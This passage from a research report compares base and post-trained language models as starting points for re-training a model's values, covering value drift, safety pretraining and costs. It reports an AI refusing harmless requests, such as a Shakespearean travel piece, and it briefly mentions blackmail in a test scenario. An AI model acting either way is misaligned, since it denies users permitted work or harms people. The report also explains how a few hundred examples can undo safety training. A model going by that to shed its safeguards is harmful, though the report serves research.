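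Tice and colleagues acknowledge their study's limits. They used small models, ran each version only once, and tested the models on choices between two written options, which is very different from carrying out a long task with tools. Their post-training also left out the reinforcement learning that leading developers use. More important for changing a model's values, the safety examples in post-training mostly concerned toxic or dangerous requests, while the test concerned deception and power-seeking, so the models' earlier leaning survived training that barely addressed it.

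### Refusals before post-training

Developers can also train a model to refuse before post-training. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a pipeline that turns harmful web text into dialogues with refusals, and then into "moral education" pages written like teaching material. Sam and colleagues used data of this kind to train models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. Depending on the model, they added the safety material at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or not at all. Models trained only on text rated safe until the safety material was added.

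With ordinary sampling, the base models that got the material after 20% or 60% of training were the least likely to complete harmful prompts. The model trained only on safe text throughout was the most likely. One possible explanation is that a model never trained on text about harmful things cannot recognise them. Whatever the cause, it is risky to guess a base model's behaviour from a description of its data, since most people would expect removing harmful text to make a model less likely to complete harmful prompts.

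*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports a similar effect from adding reflections on safety to pretraining text. Before any supervised fine-tuning, prompts designed to draw out harmful completions succeeded 9.89% of the time against the ordinary base model and 2.92% against the one trained with reflections. A variant with added hints lowered the rate to 1.01%. The paper also reports that SafeLM, an earlier safety-pretrained model, refused to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style or help design an advertisement for nappies. Later fine-tuning may have contributed to those refusals, but an outside party that starts from a base model trained this way could still inherit refusals it didn't choose.

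### How easily can an outside party override them?

Later training can change a base model's values quite easily if it targets them directly. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had models assign ships to trade routes in an invented world. Before any chat training, they trained some base models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair-trading rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then gave the models ordinary instruction training, followed by 8,192 examples of the task in which the two motives always led to the same choice, and tested them on cases where the motives conflicted.

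GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, followed the charter in 90% of these cases after training on 190 million tokens of charter documents. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that clearly favoured profit, that rate fell to 13%. The effect was weaker in the reverse experiment, where profit-seeking fell from 92% to 46%. More mid-training didn't protect the motive much. The final training used only an adapter.

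The task examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses, and the other half of the study tested the remaining two. GLM-4.5-Air complied with those two 53% of the time if it had been trained on the charter documents and 19% if it had not. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. Both gains shrank when the researchers removed demonstrations of the two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions.

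These findings are mostly reassuring for someone changing a model's values. If the schools' demonstrations show what to do about lifts on the Sabbath, whatever the base model learned about lifts probably won't matter much. The base model's leanings will mainly affect questions the demonstrations don't cover, such as the one about fertility treatment. The invented setting limits the comparison, though. No model's original pretraining had included those trading rules, whereas a base model's pretraining may have included millions of pages about abortion or religious authority, all leaning the same way. A few hundred examples might have less effect on views learned from that much text.

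The schools would also need to test the model's behaviour, not just ask about its values. In the ship experiment, the model that had switched to pursuing profit could still recall the charter, and it endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as the model that followed it.

An outside party can use the same method on a base model for its own purposes. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), researchers trained an adapter for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, using plain next-token prediction on synthetic documents about compassion for animals. The schools could do the same with commentaries and rabbinic rulings before writing any demonstrations, though the ship experiment suggests they would still need the demonstrations.

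### From raw checkpoint to near-assistant

The scale below orders base models by how directly the developer trained assistant behaviour or values into them.

| Grade | What went in before release | Example | Evidence the release would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-chatbot | Text from before chatbots were common, with no instruction data | davinci-002, approximately | A data cut-off date, or a corpus that outsiders can search |
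| Raw checkpoint | Web and possibly synthetic text, no instruction data, no annealing | Trinity-Large-TrueBase | Token count, learning-rate schedule, and the synthetic share up to that point |
| Complete, without instructions | The full pretraining run minus instruction data | Seed-OSS-36B-Base-woSyn | A list of mid-training sources, and ideally a twin trained with the data |
| Complete, with instructions | Instruction data or worked solutions in late pretraining | Olmo 3 Base, Seed-OSS-36B-Base | The amount and subjects of that data, and which models wrote it |
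| Value-shaped | Refusals, moral lessons or stories of well-behaved AIs | The experimental models of Tice and colleagues and Sam and colleagues | The documents themselves, or the specification behind them |
| Near-assistant | Many chat-format conversations, or a round of supervised fine-tuning | None confirmed | A statement of every training stage before the checkpoint |

A single scale is a simplification, because training text can change a model's values without teaching it the assistant format, or teach the format with little effect on values. The stories about well-behaved AIs contained no chat turns, yet they changed the models' choices a great deal. A large set of mathematics solutions in chat format might barely change a model's opinions. An outside party that wants to re-specify a model's values therefore needs to know not only whether the developer used instruction data, but also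 whether anyone selected or wrote text to influence those values.

Ai2 comes closest to providing full evidence because it published Olmo 3's training data, which anyone can search for dialogues, refusals or moral instruction. A paired checkpoint like ByteDance's is the next best evidence because it lets outsiders measure the effect of the extra data. Testing the base model alone is less conclusive. A checkpoint that answers politely and declines to help with a burglary may have learned this from the developer's dialogues or from chatbot transcripts on the web, and outsiders can't tell which from its answers. Qwen's published information about Qwen3.5-9B-Base is consistent with anything from a complete base without instruction data to a near-assistant, though a reply to the user's question could narrow that range considerably.

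## What does post-training do to a model's values, and how deep does it go?

Post-training often makes a model's answers on contested questions very different from its base model's, and much of the change seems to happen early, during supervised fine-tuning. The depth of the change depends on how many behaviours shift (breadth) and how well the shift survives later training, such as the schools' algebra lessons (persistence). Researchers also measure internal change, which is how far training moves the model's activations, the numbers that pass between the network's layers as it processes text.

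If post-training wears off easily, someone who wants to replace a developer's values can remove them with little effort, but the new values may wear off just as easily.

### How far do values move?

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the largest direct comparison in *Do LLMs Have Values?* They used 242 questions from the World Values Survey, which covers religion, politics, money and social life and has about 95,000 respondents in many countries. They put each question to a model in 625 invented settings that varied economic pressure, social norms, risk and hierarchy (about 150,000 queries per model). They then converted the answers into scores on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include power, tradition and benevolence. They plotted models and people together using UMAP, a method for showing many-dimensional data in two dimensions, and measured each model's distance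 from the centre of the human respondents on this plot.

The figures cover 24 pairs of base and post-trained models. The table averages the size of the change in distance, regardless of direction. For scale, the base models in these pairs started between 1.3 and 7.1 units from the human centre.

| Generation | Pairs | Average change in distance | Moved closer to people | Moved away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
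| Qwen (first) | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen1.5 | 5 | 1.9 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 5 | 1.8 | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen3 | 5 | 4.7 | 3 | 2 |
| Llama 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3 | 1 | 2.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 1 | 6.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama 3.2 | 2 | 1.4 | 1 | 1 |

Later generations mostly show larger changes, but the direction is nearly evenly split, with 11 models moving closer to people and 13 moving away. In Qwen3, the direction depends on size. The 4B, 8B and 14B models moved closer, while the 0.6B and 1.7B models moved away, with the 0.6B going from 2.4 units away to 10.6. Zhang and colleagues describe Qwen's post-training as shifting values almost directly towards people. That fits the larger Qwen3 models, but across the whole Qwen family nine models moved closer and nine moved away.

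These distances are rough. A model can move a long way sideways with little change in its distance from the centre. For example, Qwen2.5-7B ended up only 0.4 units further out, but its direction from the centre turned by about 55 degrees, which implies a move of about 4 units. UMAP also preserves which points are neighbours better than how far apart they are. And the scores depend on which values each question is supposed to measure, which five language models decided by majority vote. All five linked a question about the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity, although benevolence, Schwartz's term for concern for people close to you, looks like a more natural match.

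An outside party choosing a starting checkpoint can't assume that the base model is closer to what ordinary people think, since in 11 of the 24 pairs it was further away than the post-trained model. The party would have to test both checkpoints against its own target.

### Which stage of post-training sets the values?

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed four base models through post-training: Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights and Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion. At regular intervals they asked 550 questions on 11 contested topics, sampled five answers to each, and had GPT-4o judge whether an answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. (Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92%.) They define a model's value on a topic $T$ as its average stance:

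$$v_\theta(T) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in X_T,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,p(s \mid x, y, T)\,\big]_{s \,\in\, \{\text{support, neutral, oppose}\}}$$

Here $x$ is a question on the topic, $y$ is an answer the model writes, and $p(s \mid x, y, T)$ is the probability GPT-4o gives to stance $s$. The "drift" in a stance is the change in its average probability between two checkpoints.

Supervised fine-tuning quickly caused large drifts in the models' values. When the researchers trained the 3B Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38. That probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. When they trained the same base model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and responses, the probability of a neutral answer barely changed and the probability of a supportive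 one rose by 0.15. The models were copying the stances in their training data, where 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

Nobody assembled either dataset to teach a view on immigration, so anyone who starts from a base model to escape one developer's values may pick up another's by accident. The base model needs demonstrations before it can converse, and the convenient public collections come from other companies' chatbots. A library that trained a base model on WildChat would get much of the neutrality it wants, but it would be GPT-3.5's version, which includes the evasiveness the schools wanted to avoid.

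Preference optimisation usually changed values less. Bhatia and colleagues continued training with two popular preference datasets and three methods, including DPO. They describe the resulting drift as minimal, which is a bit strong given that one method, SimPO, raised support on climate change by 0.27, but most changes were smaller. They found that the better and worse responses in these datasets mostly took the same stance and differed in length, tone or style. This plausibly explains the small changes, since training on such pairs teaches a model little about which stance to take.

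To test this explanation, they wrote 9,453 pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. The results then depended on the method:

- PPO, the reinforcement learning method common in RLHF, hardly moved the model's stance on immigration (by 0.02 at most), probably because it penalises departures from the starting checkpoint.
- DPO strongly amplified a stance the model already favoured (a drift of 0.53 towards support for immigration), but it moved the model only partway towards a stance it rarely took.
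- SimPO, which drops the comparison with the starting checkpoint and stops pushing once the preferred response is far enough ahead, produced a modest drift of 0.15.

This suggests that the schools should write demonstrations before preference pairs. If the assistant almost never answers from Jewish law, training on pairs that rank such answers higher will have little to amplify. The two answers in each pair also need to differ in what they teach, because a pair of equally Orthodox answers, one more polished than the other, would mostly train the assistant to give polished answers.

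Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in two finished models, where supervised fine-tuning moved the ten value scores more than DPO did in 19 of 20 cases. Many of the values also moved a good deal with a prompt alone, so retraining isn't always necessary. Tradition was an exception that would worry the schools. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, no method moved it past the researchers' threshold, which they based on typical differences between countries. They class it as needing continued pretraining, but only by elimination, and fine-tuning moved tradition more than twice as far in the smaller Llama model they tested as in Qwen.

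### Does this hold for models with heavy reinforcement learning?

Bhatia and colleagues trained only small models, and none went through the long reinforcement learning that leading developers now use. The best evidence on large models trained that way comes from Google DeepMind. Its interpretability team gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning, with Gemini's usual data, then compared them with the production models, which had been through all of Google's post-training.

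The two sets of models behaved very similarly, which the researchers had not expected. The tests covered moral dilemmas, refusals of harmless requests, compliance with harmful ones, cheating on a programming task, and 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users. The researchers concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together cause most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour, but they warned against assuming the same of other model families or future versions of Gemini.

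This result makes it less likely that a long run of reinforcement learning on mathematics and code gives a model a new set of values, but it doesn't quite show that reinforcement learning leaves values unchanged. If earlier Gemini models wrote some of the demonstrations, reinforcement learning on those models could have shaped the new one through the data. The tests also concern safety more than opinions on contested questions. Someone working on another developer's finished model could reasonably start with the values that supervised fine-tuning tends to set, then check whether reinforcement learning added anything.

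*Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, a follow-up by the same Google DeepMind team, reports that removing examples of an unwanted trait before fine-tuning often works surprisingly poorly. The traits studied include negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test scenario. So if the library fine-tunes on a public dataset and deletes every example that takes sides, the model might still take sides. The library would probably do better with new demonstrations of the behaviour it wants.

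### Is the change only on the surface?

The idea that post-training is shallow goes back to 2023. Zhou and colleagues trained LIMA, a capable assistant, from a 65-billion-parameter Llama base model using just 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses. They argued that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which style to use with users. Later that year, Lin and colleagues compared the next tokens that base models and their post-trained versions produced after the same text. Most of the post-trained models' tokens were also the ones the base models ranked most likely. The differences were mostly in stylistic words, such as openings, transitions and safety disclaimers. Their method, URIAL, got assistant-like answers from a base model without any post-training by including a few examples in the prompt.

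Both results are good evidence that the assistant's manner is easy to add, but weaker evidence about values. A 200-word answer on assisted dying might differ from its opposite in only a dozen words, and one early token can decide the rest. After "I can't", a refusal follows, and the base model may assign fairly high probability to every later word. Counting changed tokens therefore tends to understate how broadly values changed. It also can't measure how persistent the change is, because it compares two fixed checkpoints.

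Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, tested persistence more directly. They argue that a post-trained model behaves like a stretched spring and tends to return to what it learned in pretraining. In their account, a little further training loosens the model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

$$|D_{\text{pre}}|\,\Delta_{\text{pre}} \approx |D_{\text{post}}|\,\Delta_{\text{post}}$$

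where $|D|$ is the amount of data and $\Delta$ is the change in the divergence between the model's output and that data. If the pretraining data is 1,000 times larger than the post-training data, the fit to the post-training data loosens 1,000 times as much. The derivation treats the model as an idealised compressor trained on all the datasets together, whereas developers train on them in sequence, so the formula is better taken as a rough picture than as a law about real models.

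The experiments are more convincing than the derivation. In one, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama base models with 7 to 13 billion weights and saved three checkpoints. They then trained later checkpoints on the responses of earlier ones, and vice versa. Training a model back towards an earlier checkpoint gave a lower training loss than training it forward in all 27 comparisons, although some of the gaps were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). Training loss is also an indirect measure, because it depends partly on how predictable each set of responses is.

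The second experiment is closer to value re-specification. The researchers trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples (favourable film reviews or safe replies), then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Performance fell steeply after the first few negative examples and then levelled off. The models with the most positive training started highest, fell fastest and ended up worse. The drop was also steeper in larger models (up to 7B) and in models with more pretraining.

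This fits poorly with the formula, which implies that the effects of a larger post-training dataset should be harder to undo. Ji and colleagues explain that more positive training moves the model further from its pretrained state, which strengthens the pull back toward it. Either way, a few hundred examples of the opposite behavior can undo the effect of thousands. Baines and colleagues' ship experiment also suggests this.

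These results suggest that a developer's values are easier to overwrite than the amount of post-training would imply. But the schools' new values would be at risk in the same way, and more so wherever text on the web tends to conflict with them. Algebra lessons don't contradict Jewish law, so they should do less damage than the reversed data in the experiment. They may still do some, since Ji and colleagues cite earlier findings that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on the spring account and links most of the reversion to examples that differ sharply from what the model would have written. On that view, the schools should write the algebra solutions in the style their assistant already uses, mix in some of the religious demonstrations, and repeat the value tests afterwards.

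None of this is settled for models trained with heavy reinforcement learning. Ji and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on models with at most 13 billion weights, and they say they lacked the resources to test the effect over a full cycle of pretraining and alignment. The Gemini comparison concerns which stage creates a behaviour, not how long the behaviour lasts. A value reinforced over thousands of reinforcement learning steps might be harder to remove, or the model might revert faster to its pretrained behaviour, as the spring account predicts.

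The evidence on internal change is thinner. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) finds that fine-tuning alters different features and layers depending on the task, and that safety training has its own pattern across the layers. The changes therefore don't appear to be uniform across the model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that training on a narrow subject biases the activations so strongly that researchers can identify the subject with simple tools. Since training on one small topic can leave a strong trace, the schools could find a trace of their lessons and know the training had registered, but they would still need to ask the model about fertility treatment.

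### The loss of variety

Post-training also tends to make a model give the same answer every time. This is a problem for distributional pluralism, which requires a model's answers to split in the same proportions as a population's. In Zhang and colleagues' value space, post-trained models occupied a smaller region than their base models, and 11 of the 21 finished models they list varied less than the least varied national group of people.

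The same thing happens in tasks unrelated to morality. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) found that aligned models pick 7 too often when asked for a random number and become almost fully predictable in some states of games such as rock-paper-scissors. Their creative writing tends to be pleasant at the expense of originality. Models that did better on common benchmarks tended to do worse on these tasks, which suggests that the loss is at least partly a side effect of what developers optimise for.

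*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) measured a related ability called in-context steerability, or how well a model adjusts its probabilities to new information in the prompt. For example, a model might be shown some of a person's survey answers and asked to predict the next one. Across 76 comparisons in three model families, post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35, raised it in 7, and made no significant difference in most of the rest. But on ordinary tests of ability, post-training helped in 8 of 24 comparisons and hurt in 2, so the models had not simply become worse at learning from examples.

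Accuracy counts only the model's top answer, so it misses most of the damage. The loss on the correct answer shows more because it depends on how much probability the model gave that answer. These results are for predicting individual people's answers to the World Values Survey. The last column converts the loss into a typical (geometric mean) probability, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Accuracy, base → post-trained | Loss, base → post-trained | Typical probability of the correct answer |
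|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.1% → 40.4% | 1.50 → 4.10 | 22% → 1.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.1% → 40.6% | 1.74 → 4.35 | 18% → 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6% → 39.4% | 1.57 → 1.76 | 21% → 17% |

The post-trained Gemma and Qwen models pick the right answer nearly as often as their base models, but when they are wrong, they assign almost no probability to what the person really said. Post-training did much less damage to Llama, so the damage depends on the developer's recipe. Sorensen and colleagues also show that training can preserve variety. They trained base models on data from more than 40 sources in which many answers are valid, such as the opinions of different people. On held-out multiple-choice tasks, these models had a lower loss than the base models in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other.

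A base model's answers vary, but not necessarily in the same proportions as the public's. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers with ten large American datasets on subjects including income, health, drug use, crime and political views. One question asks whether a person of a given age has ever used marijuana, and the researchers compare the model's probability of "yes" with the share in a national survey. The models did poorly overall, and the researchers conclude that language models don't naturally absorb such statistics from their training text. A base model that gives varied answers about assisted dying may therefore reflect the views of people who write about it online, which could be very different from the public's. Matching a population's proportions requires survey data as well as a suitable checkpoint.

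### How far is each checkpoint from the values someone wants?

Suppose, as an invented example, that people ask a model whether assisted dying should be legal. The base model says yes 30% of the time, gives a balanced account with no verdict 50% of the time, and says no 20% of the time. After post-training, those figures are 2%, 95% and 3%, so its answers vary much less.

A town council wants the model's answers to match a survey of residents, which came out at 40%, 40% and 20%. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a model's probabilities $q$ are from the target $t$:

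$$\mathrm{KL}(t, q) = \sum_i t_i \log\frac{t_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is the model's average extra loss on answers drawn from the target, compared with a model that matches the target exactly. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. For the council, the base model's divergence is 0.026 nats and the post-trained model's is 1.23. Nearly all of the post-trained model's divergence comes from "yes", which it answers 2% of the time, compared with the target's 40%.

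The public library instead wants a balanced account almost every time, say 5%, 90% and 5%, which reverses the order. The schools might want "no" 95% of the time, which is far from both checkpoints.

| Target (yes / balanced / no) | Divergence from base model | Divergence from post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Council: 40 / 40 / 20 | 0.026 | 1.23 |
| Library: 5 / 90 / 5 | 0.37 | 0.023 |
| Schools: 1 / 4 / 95 | 1.35 | 3.15 |

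So the base model is closer to what the council and the schools want. The finished model is closer to what the library wants, because post-training has already made most of the changes the library wants, at least on this question.

These divergences don't measure how much training each model would need. The council's divergence from the post-trained model is about 48 times its divergence from the base model, but the log-odds between "yes" and a balanced account, which are closer to what training adjusts, have to move only about 8 times as far (3.9 against 0.5). Training also pushes harder where the error is larger. In supervised fine-tuning, the push on an answer's score is proportional to the gap between its target and current probability. For "yes", that gap is 0.38 in the post-trained model and 0.10 in the base model.

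The training method also matters. With supervised fine-tuning, the council can supply the "yes" answers itself. Reinforcement learning can reinforce a "yes" only after the model produces one, which the post-trained model does only once in 50 attempts, compared with about once in three for the base model. But the base model's 30%, 50% and 20% are shares of only the replies that answer the question, and the council would also have to pay to teach it to converse.

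The divergence also covers only one question. The council could train either checkpoint to match its residents' views on assisted dying and find that the model still gives a balanced account 95% of the time when asked about abortion.

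## Is it cheaper to re-specify values from the base model or from the finished one?

For most purposes, starting from the finished model takes less computing, often by a factor of a hundred or more. A base model needs a lot of training unrelated to values before it can hold a conversation, and the finished model has already had that training. Starting from the base model makes most sense for someone who wants varied answers, or who wants the model to apply a doctrine well beyond the examples they can write, though even then the evidence for it is indirect.

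### The two routes, step by step

If the Orthodox schools start from a base model, they have to build a whole assistant:

1. They fine-tune it on general demonstrations, so that it answers questions, stops when it has finished and follows instructions about format.
2. They teach it to reason, using worked solutions and then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.
3. They teach it to use tools, such as a search engine for rabbinic rulings.
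4. They train in their values with their own demonstrations, followed by preference pairs.
5. They test all of this and repeat whatever went wrong.

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes a small version of this route. The researchers took a public instruction dataset, used a language model to remove examples relevant to any value on a long list, and fine-tuned base models on 19,748 of the remaining examples. They then trained a separate copy for each of 49 values, using 4,000 preference pairs per value. They dropped the other values because public preference data had too few suitable pairs. The schools would probably have the same problem, since few public pairs involve Jewish law. Another option is to mix the value examples into the general ones, and *A Unified Moral-Value Dataset for Instruction Tuning* (2026) tests several mixing ratios.

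The process is shorter when starting from the finished model. The schools ask the model a few hundred questions to find where it departs from their teaching, write demonstrations and preference pairs for those areas, and train an adapter on them. They mix in some ordinary examples to preserve the model's skills, then test both values and skills. If the model reasons before it answers, the demonstrations should probably include reasoning that leads to the new answer. Otherwise the model may stop reasoning, or its reasoning may still lead to the developer's position.

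The schools have to write the value examples and test the result on either route. The base route is therefore cheaper only if

$$C_{\text{skills}} < C_{\text{override}} + C_{\text{repair}}$$

where $C_{\text{skills}}$ is the cost of building a capable assistant, $C_{\text{override}}$ is the extra training needed to displace the developer's values, and $C_{\text{repair}}$ is the cost of restoring any skill that this training damages. Since a few hundred opposing examples can undo thousands of earlier ones, as Ji and colleagues found in small models, the right-hand side is usually small.

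### The compute arithmetic

A common rule of thumb for training compute is

$$C \approx 6\,N\,D$$

where $N$ is the number of active weights and $D$ the number of tokens. The result is in FLOP, single additions or multiplications. Each active weight takes part in about two operations per token when the model reads the text, and working out the update takes about four more. (An adapter saves up to a third of this, because the frozen weights need no updates of their own.)

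This example uses a model with 13 billion active weights, pretrained on 17 trillion tokens, the figures *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* gives for Trinity Large. The last two columns assume 400 trillion operations per second per GPU and $2 per GPU-hour, as in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025).

| Job | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
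| Pretraining | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 920,000 | $1.8 million |
| Full supervised post-training | 20 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 1,100 | $2,200 |
| Narrow fine-tuning | 20 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.1 | $2 |

On these figures, pretraining takes 850 times as much compute as full supervised post-training, which in turn takes 1,000 times as much as narrow fine-tuning. An outside party that starts from a published base model doesn't have to repeat the pretraining, and one that starts from a finished model also avoids most of the supervised post-training.

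The table's absolute costs are much too low. Arcee AI reports that pretraining Trinity Large took 33 days on 2,048 Nvidia B300 processors, or about 1.6 million GPU-hours. Those chips are much faster than the table assumes. Memory also adds to the cost. At 16 bits each, all 400 billion weights take up 800 gigabytes, so even the $2 job needs a machine with many GPUs unless the party compresses the weights.

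The table leaves out failed runs and reinforcement learning, which is probably the largest omission on the base route. Ettinger and colleagues had little theory to predict good settings for Olmo 3's post-training, which took about 16% of the project's calendar time. The table puts post-training at about 0.1% of pretraining.

Staff and data can cost far more than the compute. Suppose the schools' 20 million tokens consist of 40,000 examples of 500 tokens each, and a teacher needs ten minutes to write one. Writing them all would take about 6,700 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work for one person, for a training run that costs a few dollars. In practice the schools would write far fewer examples, or have teachers correct drafts written by a model. But the staff and data costs are about the same whichever checkpoint the schools choose.

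### What real projects have spent

*Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models that Nous Research trained to be "neutrally-aligned", with far fewer refusals than usual. The dataset has about 5 million examples and 19 billion tokens, and Nous trained on it for about three passes, or 56 billion tokens in total. The 14-billion-parameter version started from Qwen3's base model. Teknium, Jin and colleagues say only that the larger ones began from the "405B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1", without specifying whether these were base or Instruct checkpoints.

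*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious project by the start-up Prime Intellect. It took GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a base model from the Chinese developer Z.ai with 106 billion weights (12 billion active), and gave it two rounds of supervised fine-tuning, then large-scale reinforcement learning. The first round used about 217 billion tokens, more than ten times the 20 billion in the arithmetic above. The whole project, including trial runs, took two months on 512 H200 processors.

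At the other extreme, *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) reports training adapters on models with 7 or 8 billion weights in about three hours per value on a single A100. The demonstrated change is narrow, because the survey questions used to test the adapters came from the same family of templates as the training questions.

The table uses a price of $2 per GPU-hour for every project. Newer processors rent for more, so the costs are for comparison only.

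| Project | Work done | GPU-hours | At $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter for one value, 7–8B model | Narrow fine-tuning | about 3 | $6 |
| Hermes 4 14B | Supervised fine-tuning (main stage) | 4,454 | $8,900 |
| Hermes 4 405B | Supervised fine-tuning | 71,616 | $143,000 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | All post-training, with repeats | up to 221,000 | $440,000 |
| INTELLECT-3 | All post-training, with trial runs | up to 740,000 | $1.5 million |
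| Trinity Large | Pretraining only | 1.6 million | $3.2 million |

The Olmo and INTELLECT-3 figures assume that the whole cluster was busy throughout, so they are upper limits. The formula puts INTELLECT-3's first round of fine-tuning at about 11,000 GPU-hours, only 1.5% of that model's total. Most of the rest presumably went to reinforcement learning and trial runs.

An outside party that makes its own base model pays much more. Arcee AI puts the cost of its whole programme, including salaries, data and storage, at $20 million. The programme produced four models in six months, so that figure includes the cost of learning to make a large base model. Small base models are now cheap. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a base model of about 2 billion weights trained on consumer graphics cards for about $5,000, but a model that small would make a weak assistant.

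Hermes 4 14B shows what a modest budget gives up. Nous Research and Alibaba both post-trained the same Qwen3 base model, so differences between the results come from post-training. These scores are for the two models' reasoning modes:

| Test | Hermes 4 14B | Alibaba's Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 55.4 | 77.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 42.5 | 61.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 60.2 | 62.0 |
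| IFEval (following instructions) | 74.8 | 91.6 |
| RefusalBench (higher mostly means fewer refusals) | 74.3 | 42.2 |

Nous Research got the change in refusals it wanted on RefusalBench, its own test of 166 prompts. In three of the test's 32 categories, such as suicide and self-harm, the score goes up when the model refuses. Nous Research's model is well behind Alibaba's, however, at mathematics, programming and following instructions. The 14B model also reasoned until it reached its context limit 60% of the time on the programming test, so the team added an unplanned second round of fine-tuning to teach it to stop.

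INTELLECT-3 had the opposite result, beating Z.ai's own post-trained version of the same base model by 8% on LiveCodeBench. An outside party can therefore match or exceed a developer's post-training, at least on the skills it trains for. But Prime Intellect used up to 160 times as many GPU-hours as Nous Research did on the 14B model, and it was trying to improve reasoning and tool use, not to instill particular values.

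### Experiments that compare starting checkpoints

Projects like these differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the starting checkpoint. Two studies tested this effect more directly, though neither involved training a model's values.

*Intern-S1* (2025) reports an experiment by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which wanted to turn an existing open model into a science specialist. The researchers fine-tuned both the base and finished versions of a small model, once directly and once after further pretraining. The finished version did better only on coding, and the two performed about equally on the other benchmarks.

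The researchers guess that the original developer's post-training added new coding skill, but in other subjects mostly drew out what the base model could already do. If that is right, starting from the base model wastes little unless the original post-training built new ability, in which case it wastes a lot.

They also checked whether the finished model's answers had become too uniform for reinforcement learning, which depends on varied attempts. On mathematics prompts, the base model's entropy, a measure of how spread out its next-token probabilities are, was 0.19, and the finished model's was 0.15 after further pretraining. They thought the gap was small enough to make up by adjusting the training settings. But a model can stay fairly varied in how it solves an equation and still give the same verdict on assisted dying every time, so these figures are weak evidence about whether the finished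 model would suit the council that wants its residents' range of opinion represented.

In *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, Sivapiran and Uddin (2026) trained the base and finished versions of five models, with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, to write better code, using supervised fine-tuning and then preference optimisation. On tests of whether the code works, base models improved by an average of 28.8% and finished models by 4.9%. They report severe failure rates of 0% for base models and 20% for finished ones. They therefore describe base models as more malleable and finished models as more stable but riskier to train further.

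The underlying scores are less clear-cut. This table gives results for three of the models before and after DPO training. HumanEval is the percentage of programming problems solved, and code quality is a ten-point rating by a language model.

| Model and test | Base start, before → after | Finished start, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, HumanEval | 37.2 → 53.0 | 61.0 → 56.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, code quality | 0.03 → 0.03 | 5.42 → 6.53 |
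| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, HumanEval | 72.0 → 73.8 | 85.4 → 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, code quality | 1.27 → 1.42 | 7.59 → 7.58 |
| CodeLlama 7B, HumanEval | 3.0 → 1.8 | 39.0 → 37.2 |
| CodeLlama 7B, code quality | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

Percentage gains make the base models' improvement look larger because their starting scores were so low. In absolute terms, the largest improvement in code quality in the study was in a finished model, Llama 3 8B, while its base version's score did not change. The trained base models also usually scored lower than the finished ones. One exception was on MBPP, another programming test, where the base version of Llama 3 8B reached 69.0% after training, compared with 64.6% for the finished version.

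The failure rates are even weaker evidence. With five models, the 20% rate for finished versions represents a single model, CodeLlama, whose finished version scored under 1 out of 10 for quality before the training made it worse. The 0% rate for base versions is hard to reconcile with the base version of CodeLlama losing 40% of its HumanEval score, because the paper's introduction calls a fall of that size a "catastrophic failure".

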